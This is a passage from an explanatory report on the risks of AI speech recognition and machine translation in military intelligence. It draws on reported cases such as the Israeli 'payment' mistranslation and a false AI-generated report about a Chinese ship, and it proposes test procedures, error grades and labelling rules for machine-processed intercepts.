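That is reassuring only if the three misses are unrelated. If the software never learned the word for "launcher" in the man's dialect, it will miss all three. In one test, Whisper large-v3 never labeled Pashto audio as Pashto, so an agency that uses it to sort calls could search its Pashto calls and find none. The people most likely to be missing from an index are those who speak poorly supported dialects, use bad lines or talk in code, and many of the people an agency most wants to find do at least one of these.

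### What the Israeli cases establish

The Israeli military told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any phone conversation translated from Arabic, or any intelligence used to identify a target. This sensible rule may well have stopped many errors, but in the "payment" case, someone was verifying the translation and still missed the error. It was hard to notice because the wrong translation is a real meaning of the word.

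The rule is also weaker if the officer reads only text, because an Arabic sentence that the recognizer invented will match its translation.

The time available for review also matters. Mimran said that reviewing and approving a single airstrike once took up to 20 people a day or more, whereas the military now approves hundreds a week. Early in the war, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet each recommended target, according to the Post. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender suggested, which is too little time to play a forty-second call.

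The officer who described the "payment" error also told AP about a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which was attached to several people's profiles as the only incriminating evidence. The file was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high-school students from one area of Gaza. The system had misclassified the document, though it may have translated the title correctly, since "finals" is a correct name for exams. Anyone who read Arabic and opened the file could have seen the mistake.

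Both of these cases were near misses. The officer also made the stronger claim that he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but AP does not say how many or connect any death to one. The account comes from one anonymous person, but it is credible because he describes specific errors of a kind that translation software is known to make.

AP's review of Microsoft data indicates that the military heavily used transcription and translation tools after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The data did not identify the models. AP mentioned that Whisper can invent text but did not establish that the military used Whisper on intercepts.

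The "payment" story has changed in retelling. In the August 2026 Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the software had mistaken "payment" for "payload" and that people were added to a target list before someone caught the error. AP's original article mentions a launcher grip rather than a payload, and says only that people could have been added. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Khlaaf has also said that the Israeli military automatically added people to target lists "purely based on keywords" in machine-translated communications. AP's article describes no such automatic step, and an Israeli intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

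The Post's investigation adds evidence of a broader problem. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found some Arabic-processing systems inaccurate because they failed to interpret important slang words and phrases. This is stronger evidence than a single anecdote, and it matches what officers later said about Unit 8200's own Arabic chatbot. But the article gives no error rate, so it is unclear how often such failures affected a decision.

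### An arrest over a greeting

The clearest public case of a machine mistranslation leading to action against someone involved a Facebook post rather than an intercept. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated as "attack them". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police held the man briefly and released him once they realized the mistake.

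The post included a photo of the man next to a bulldozer. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photo seemed to support the translation, but it would not have looked suspicious with a correct translation. An agency that asks for a second piece of evidence should therefore check whether that evidence would look suspicious on its own.

The translation software was from 2017, and current systems would be far less likely to mistranslate "good morning". But the failure to ask an Arabic speaker had nothing to do with software quality. An Arabic speaker could have prevented the arrest in a few seconds by reading the original post. With an intercepted call, the agency would also have had to find and play the recording.

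### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a false intelligence report described it as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with classified signals intelligence, according to WMAL's *AI Error Nearly Led U.S. Military to Intercept Chinese Ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting. The chatbot misidentified material listed in a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to format the finding as a normal intelligence report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Commanders treated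 it like any other report. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked at the report more closely, found that its contents came from AI, and stopped the operation.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. All these articles rely on CNN's four anonymous sources, so the wider coverage does not make the story more certain.

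None of these accounts gives the language of the manifest or suggests that software misread or mistranslated it, and the chatbot may have drawn a false conclusion from accurate text. The case is still relevant because the standard format made the chatbot's guess look like a finding that an analyst had checked, and the same could happen to an invented sentence in a transcript. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

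### When investigators cannot trace the error

Officials in the ship case discovered that AI had produced the finding, but investigators may not be able to do so after an attack. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A US official had said that machine learning helped identify the targets for that night's strikes, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the military had used it in this case, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the official had described.

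The case shows that a military can lose track of which tools contributed to a strike, though it reveals nothing about translation because the AI involved finds objects in images. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not examined the technology used to select the targets. Such an assessment would be unlikely to discover that a mistranslated call had caused a death, so the lack of a confirmed death from machine translation is weak evidence that none has occurred.

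A strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023 killed three girls and their grandmother in a car. An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, and that the mistake could have happened at any stage, from old information about the house to the choice of vehicle. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

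Keeping a record of each step takes little effort by comparison. The US agency that analyzes satellite images now adds a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products. Readers who see the disclosure know to be careful, but an investigator also needs the recording, the first transcript and every later version to find an error.

### Too few linguists

Supporters of these tools argue convincingly that agencies collect far more than their linguists can process, and that leaving material untranslated can also do harm. In 2002, news organizations reported that the NSA had intercepted two Arabic messages on September 10, 2001, but had not translated them until September 12. One said "Tomorrow is zero hour". Neither named a target, so a faster translation might not have prevented the attacks, but an analyst would have wanted to read them a day earlier.

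The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that the three branches of the British military had fewer than 500 people with professional-level language skills in 2016. American guidelines call for at least 80% of special operations forces to have a minimum level of language proficiency, but only three of the Army's eight active-duty special operations formations met that target in 2023. Recruiting native speakers is slow because they need security clearance. Training more linguists takes years, and a new conflict may require a language that few of them know.

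Human linguists also make mistakes and sometimes change the message deliberately. According to the same article, local interpreters in the Vietnam War altered translations to avoid upsetting their American employers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that sorting Israel's raw intelligence by hand would be impossible, and that using AI at this stage reduces the number of analysts needed and avoids errors caused by fatigue.

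Officials also claim that AI improves the results. The Israeli military told AP that its tools make intelligence "more accurate and more effective" and have often helped minimize civilian casualties. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that identifying enemy capabilities faster would shorten a war and reduce casualties. Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, says faster AI-enabled intelligence work makes previously impossible missions possible, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He also warned that adversaries' use of AI is undermining confidence in digital information.

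These claims could be true even if every error described above is real, because software that finds more evidence could improve most decisions and still produce some terrible ones. But neither the officials nor the critics have given error rates for translation, and the officials' statements cover many kinds of AI. Many of the critics are anonymous, and some had opposed the changes inside the military. So outsiders cannot tell whether machine translation has made Israeli or American intelligence more accurate overall.

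The shortage of linguists is also partly a result of agencies' own choices. Yossi Sariel, who became commander of Unit 8200 in 2021, had written in a book that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. The Post reported that the unit cut Arabic specialists under Sariel and other leaders, and that by October 2023 about 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. An agency that replaces linguists with software will soon depend on that software because it has too few linguists left to do the work.

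Two former senior commanders told the Post that this focus on AI was a significant reason why the October 7 attack surprised Israel. That is hard to prove, since intelligence failures usually have several causes. An experienced analyst had already found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time, a problem that faster translation would not have solved.

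Israel has since changed course. In 2025 the head of the Intelligence Corps' language school said the war had shown "how wrong it was to believe that technology can replace human beings" in language work, and that the military planned to enlist more people for it. Someone who runs a language school has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the recruitment plan suggests that others in the military agreed.

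### An unread backlog and a machine-read one

Whether software is better than nothing depends on what happens to its output. An agency might intercept 10,000 calls a day, of which 20 contain something important. Its linguists can listen to 500 of them. The software transcribes and translates every call, and flags 14 of the 20 important ones along with 2% of the other 9,980, or about 200. This example assumes for now that a linguist who listens to a call always judges it correctly.

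| | Nobody reads the calls | Linguists pick 500 at random | Software alone | Linguists check what the software flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important calls found | 0 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Important calls missed | 20 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| False findings passed on | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Calls a linguist hears | 0 | 500 | 0 | 214 |

The random choice is a little unfair to the linguists, who would normally start with known phone numbers. If that helped them find five times as many important calls, they would find five, still far fewer than 14.

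The software alone finds 14 important calls that would otherwise have stayed hidden in an unread backlog, but it also passes on about 14 false findings for every real one. That could be acceptable for choosing which calls to process next, where a mistake wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but it would be indefensible for choosing whom to arrest or bomb. Readers of the reports also cannot tell the 14 real findings from the 200 false ones, so even the real findings lose much of their value.

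Under these assumptions, the backlog is a strong argument for using software to choose which calls linguists hear, but it does not justify replacing the linguists. Checking the flagged calls takes less than half of their time and removes all the false findings.

That advantage shrinks when the assumptions change. On a poor channel, the software might flag 5% of the unimportant calls, for a total of 513 flags, slightly more than the linguists can check. If the agency cuts its staff until the linguists can hear only 100 calls a day, they will find six or seven of the important ones.

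The quality of the review matters even more. Suppose hurried linguists accept one false flag in ten, making the same kind of mistake that the person who checked "payment" initially made. They would pass on 20 false findings with the 14 real ones. Most of the findings would be wrong, even though an Arabic speaker had reviewed every one and any rule requiring review had been satisfied.

In the original example, the linguists still have time for 286 more calls. If they picked at random from the unflagged calls, they would find another important one only about once every five or six days. They would probably do better to pick calls in dialects the software handles badly, calls on poor lines, and calls from which the detector removed long stretches.

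One advantage of an unread backlog is that everyone knows it is unread. Once software has processed all 10,000 calls, an agency may report that it has covered them, even though no person has heard 9,500 of them and the software did not flag six important ones. The agency should count calls that only software has processed separately from those a linguist has heard, so that a commander who asks whether anyone mentioned an attack learns how many calls a person checked.

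## Testing a system before it is used on intercepts and documents

Vendors' scores on public recordings are a poor guide to how a system will perform on intercepts, so an agency has to test the system on its own material, with its own linguists. The procedure below extends the earlier single-dialect test to the whole system, from the recording or page to the English text an analyst reads.

### Building the test set

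1. **List the conditions.** A condition is one language or dialect on one channel or type of document, such as Gazan Arabic on mobile phones or handwritten Dari letters. Each condition gets its own test and its own result.

2. **Choose items at random from recent traffic, without trimming them.** Take one segment per call where possible. Segments from the same call share a line, a pair of voices and a topic, so ten of them are much weaker evidence than ten segments from ten calls. Zolkepli kept all the segments of a recording together when separating real-world test data from training data, because a dozen can come from one call.

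3. **Add items whose correct output is nothing.** These include line hiss, engine noise, hold music, blank pages, and pages that two linguists cannot read. For an unreadable page, "[illegible]" also counts as correct. Zolkepli's silent clips combine six levels of background noise with seven lengths. That design is worth copying, because both noise and length affect how often Whisper invents text.

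4. **Add real speech that contains the phrases models invent.** Without it, a system that deletes speech could get the best score. The simplest source is calls in which people really do say "thank you". Zolkepli used synthetic voices and tested each phrase alone, with pure digital silence around it, and with faint room noise around it. An agency should use hiss from its own receivers. Synthetic voices also need checking, since one speech generator used what was nearly a single voice in 33 of 74 languages.

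5. **Include repeated words.** People say "yes, yes, yes" and repeat call signs, so both looping and deleting the repeats are errors. Zolkepli tested this with clips that repeat a sound an exact number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, the turbo version of Whisper wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the clip contained.

6. **Have two linguists write the correct version before they see any machine output.** Where they cannot agree on what a passage contains, the correct output is "[unintelligible]". A fluent sentence there counts as a fabrication, even if it might be a lucky guess.

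7. **Keep the test set away from the developers.** The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, requires an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data and that testers never give to them. The set must also allow for erroneous inputs and grow over time. If a vendor hosts the system, running the test sends the vendor the recordings, so the agency should run the system on its own computers.

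8. **Test the whole chain with its real settings.** Save the output of every step, so that linguists can see where each error started.

A test set made up of recordings on which the current system failed is useful for checking whether a fix worked, but it makes any other system look better than it is. On clips that Zolkepli had collected because Whisper large-v3 looped on them, the turbo version looped on only 17.2%. But on ordinary speech in 58 languages, turbo looped on 4.7% of clips and large-v3 on 0.9%.

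### Grading errors by their consequences

Linguists should grade each error by what a reader might do because of it.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could change whom an agency acts against, or when, where or whether it acts | A lost "not", "40 rifles" for "14 rifles", an invented promise to send men |
| Serious | Gives a false idea of the conversation but is unlikely to lead to action | A greeting translated as a question about color |
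| Minor | Leaves the meaning intact | "Those trucks" for "the trucks" |

The linguists should not know which system produced the text. An analyst should help with the grading, because a linguist may not know which weapon parts or place names matter. If two graders often disagree about what is critical, they need a clearer definition before they continue.

The agency then calculates five scores for each condition:

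| Score | What to count |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Segments or pages with any invented content, with a separate figure for items that should be empty |
| Omission | Clear sentences in the linguists' version that are missing from the output |
| Critical-item errors | Names, numbers, dates, places and negations that are wrong, missing or added |
| Speaker errors | Words assigned to the wrong speaker |
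| Word error rate | All wrong, missing and added words (for pages, use character error rate as well) |

The agency should set a limit for each score before the test and require the system to meet all of them. In a single combined grade, good spelling could offset invented names. A combined grade could also hide trade-offs, such as when a stricter voice activity detector reduces fabrications but increases omissions.

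Automatic detectors of invented text cannot replace the linguists here, because most of their flags are false alarms when inventions are rare.

### How an average hides a bad language

Suppose an agency tests two systems on 900 Arabic segments and 100 Pashto segments, roughly the mix in its traffic. The table shows how many segments contain invented text.

| | Arabic | Pashto | All segments |
|---|---|---|---|
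| System A | 9 of 900 (1%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
| System B | 27 of 900 (3%) | 4 of 100 (4%) | 31 of 1,000 (3.1%) |

System A has the better average, but it invents text in one in five Pashto segments. If a crisis made Pashto half of the traffic, System A's overall rate would rise to 10.5% and System B's to 3.5%, with no change to either program. The agency might do best to use System A for Arabic and System B for Pashto, but it would need separate rates for each language to see this.

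Real results vary even more. In the 58-language test by Zolkepli, the character error rate of Whisper large-v3 was about 1% for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but 144% for Somali, 158% for Khmer and 181% for Amharic. An agency that saw only the median (7.5%) or the mean (about 30%) would not know that Whisper is useless for its Somali calls. The test used only 20 clips per language, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

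The average rate of invented text also depends on the share of test items that are empty. Suppose a system invents text in 2% of segments with speech and 10% of segments without any. If half of the test segments are empty, the combined rate is 6%. If only 30% of real traffic is empty, the rate in use will be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%.

### How many segments to test

A test that finds no fabrication does not prove that the rate is zero. Let p be the true share of segments with invented text. If the segments are independent, the chance of finding none in n segments is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

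(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 300 segments finds no invented text, the upper bound on the system's fabrication rate is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but a system with a rate above 1% would produce at least one fabrication in such a test at least about 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 segments with no fabrications. An agency that processes 10,000 segments a day may need that stricter standard, because at a rate of 1% about 100 of them would contain invented text.

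A system can still pass if the linguists find a few fabrications, but the test has to be larger.

| Fabrications found | Segments needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The shorter test often rejects good systems. A system that invents text in one segment per thousand has a 26% chance of failing a 299-segment test that allows no fabrications, but less than a 1% chance of failing a 773-segment test that allows three.

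The agency must choose the size of the test in advance and count every attempt. A system with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-segment test by luck. If the vendor can try ten times with new segments, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%.

The formula also assumes independent segments. If 300 segments come from only ten calls, and each call is either entirely good or entirely bad, the test amounts to ten observations. The upper bound is then 26% instead of 1%.

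These numbers apply to each condition separately. Three dialects on four channels make 12 conditions, which require 3,600 segments. If one linguist takes ten minutes to transcribe, translate and grade each segment, the work takes 600 hours, or 15 full working weeks. The second linguist doubles the total hours. An agency that cannot spare the time should test only the conditions that matter most and restrict how analysts use the output in the others.

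### What analysts may do with the output

Passing a test shows that a system rarely invents text under the conditions tested. Any particular sentence may still be wrong, so the permitted use should also depend on whether a linguist has checked the passage.

| Status of the text | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| The system failed or never took the test for this condition | Search only, with a warning that an empty result proves nothing |
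| The system passed, but no linguist has checked the passage | Search, and choosing what linguists hear or read first |
| A linguist has checked the passage against the recording or page | Quotation in a report |

The label that the US satellite-imagery agency puts on its AI-generated products is a good model for machine-processed intercepts. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, it carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and shows which steps a machine did, such as analyzing the image or sending out the product. Listing the steps is more useful than a general warning, because a reader of an intercept needs to know whether a machine transcribed the call, translated it, summarized it or did all three.

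A label around a page is easily lost when someone copies one sentence into an email, so the label for text should be part of the sentence, for example: "[Machine transcript and translation, unchecked, call 4471, 0:04–0:09] The road is open and the men are ready." Software can add this automatically whenever someone copies or exports a line. A summary should keep the label of its least-checked source, and the word "unchecked" should stay until a linguist has checked the text and recorded the check.

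The call number and times in the label should open the recording at that point. For a document, the link should open the image of the line. The agency should keep the original for at least as long as the text is searchable. Otherwise, a linguist may be unable to check a suspicious sentence years later.

The agency should repeat the test after every update, because an update can make a system much worse in one language, as happened with Google's Somali translations. Changes to a prompt, a noise filter or the program that runs the model count as updates too. The old version should stay in service until the new one passes. Some of the test items should be new each time, because developers gradually adapt a system to a test they keep repeating.

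**Random audits.** Linguists should check a random sample of the output for each condition every week, because traffic can change while the software stays the same. People switch phones, slang spreads, and new radios appear on the network. If the fabrication rate rises to 5%, a sample of 20 segments has a 64% chance of including at least one fabrication, and two weekly samples together have an 87% chance. If the system is unchanged, clean samples can be pooled across weeks, and at 20 segments a week they total 300 after 15 weeks.

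### American rules on sourcing and labels

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and to separate the underlying information from their own judgments. The directive does not mention AI or translation, but an unchecked machine translation affects the credibility of a source, so analysts should disclose it under the first requirement.

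Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a citation should refer to the most original source that presents the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis", and must include an identifier that lets readers find it. An analyst who knows no Arabic could argue that the English translation is that source, and the citation would then lead to the translation instead of the recording. The directive covers only finished analysis that agencies distribute, so it does not apply to an error in a search index or a person's profile.

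Directive 505, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes much closer to the output rules above. It requires agencies to:

- tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive;
- keep AI output traceable to its input as far as practicable;
- audit their AI periodically and keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance.

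The directive has wide exceptions. Agencies can leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, and each agency decides how often to test. Only the directive's risk-management framework applies to AI that is free to the public and that no intelligence agency has modified. An unmodified download of Whisper seems to fit that description.

Congress narrowed this last gap in December 2025. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* extends intelligence AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to public models running on classified systems. It also orders the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, and lists machine translation among the uses they must cover. The section sets no deadline for the standards and does not mention speech recognition or document reading, although its list of uses is not exhaustive. A companion provision, ETO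 AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate how well its AI performs.

The three directives appear to remain in force. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, marks some directives as rescinded or withdrawn, but none of these three. Its latest entry is from March 2025, so it is weak evidence for late 2026. The evidence is better for Directive 203, because a Senate committee approved a bill in August 2026 that would write it into law.

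The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes two other relevant parts of that bill. One would order a review of how agencies label information that AI has generated or modified. The other would require labels on AI output that helps develop or inform lethal targeting. That requirement might have helped in a case like the "payment" mistranslation, had it happened in an American agency, but only if the label stayed with the translation all the way to the target list.

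### Military testing rules and public evaluations

American defense policy on testing these systems has a large gap. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, though the department promises to update it when test procedures for generative AI mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It clearly does not cover a chatbot that translates documents, but officials could argue either way about Whisper, which learned from labelled examples but also generates text.

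This exclusion is understandable, because a test for software that sorts images into fixed categories does not work for software that can write any sentence. But the manual's rules on independent test data do not depend on the type of model, so an agency could follow them voluntarily.

ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives the department until June 1, 2027 to complete a broader, standard framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. To count as major, a system needs at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. A translation tool used by one small intelligence unit could therefore escape the assessment, even if its output affects decisions about whom to attack.

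Public government evaluations offer limited help to buyers. Neither NIST's emergency-radio tests nor the MATERIAL program measured how often a system invents a sentence. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This should make it harder for developers to train on the test, but an agency would still need results for its own languages and channels.

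ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes a 2026 request in which the Pentagon and ODNI also sought outside help, asking for test software and benchmarks that work at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels. The benchmarks must be hard to game and must distinguish strong systems from weak ones. The request also calls for tests of whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

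An intelligence agency could run that comparison on a small scale. One group of linguists would work from the recordings alone, and another would have the recordings and the machine's draft. If the group with the draft works faster but lets through more critical errors, the linguists are probably trusting the draft too much. The agency should then have them listen to each recording before they read the draft.
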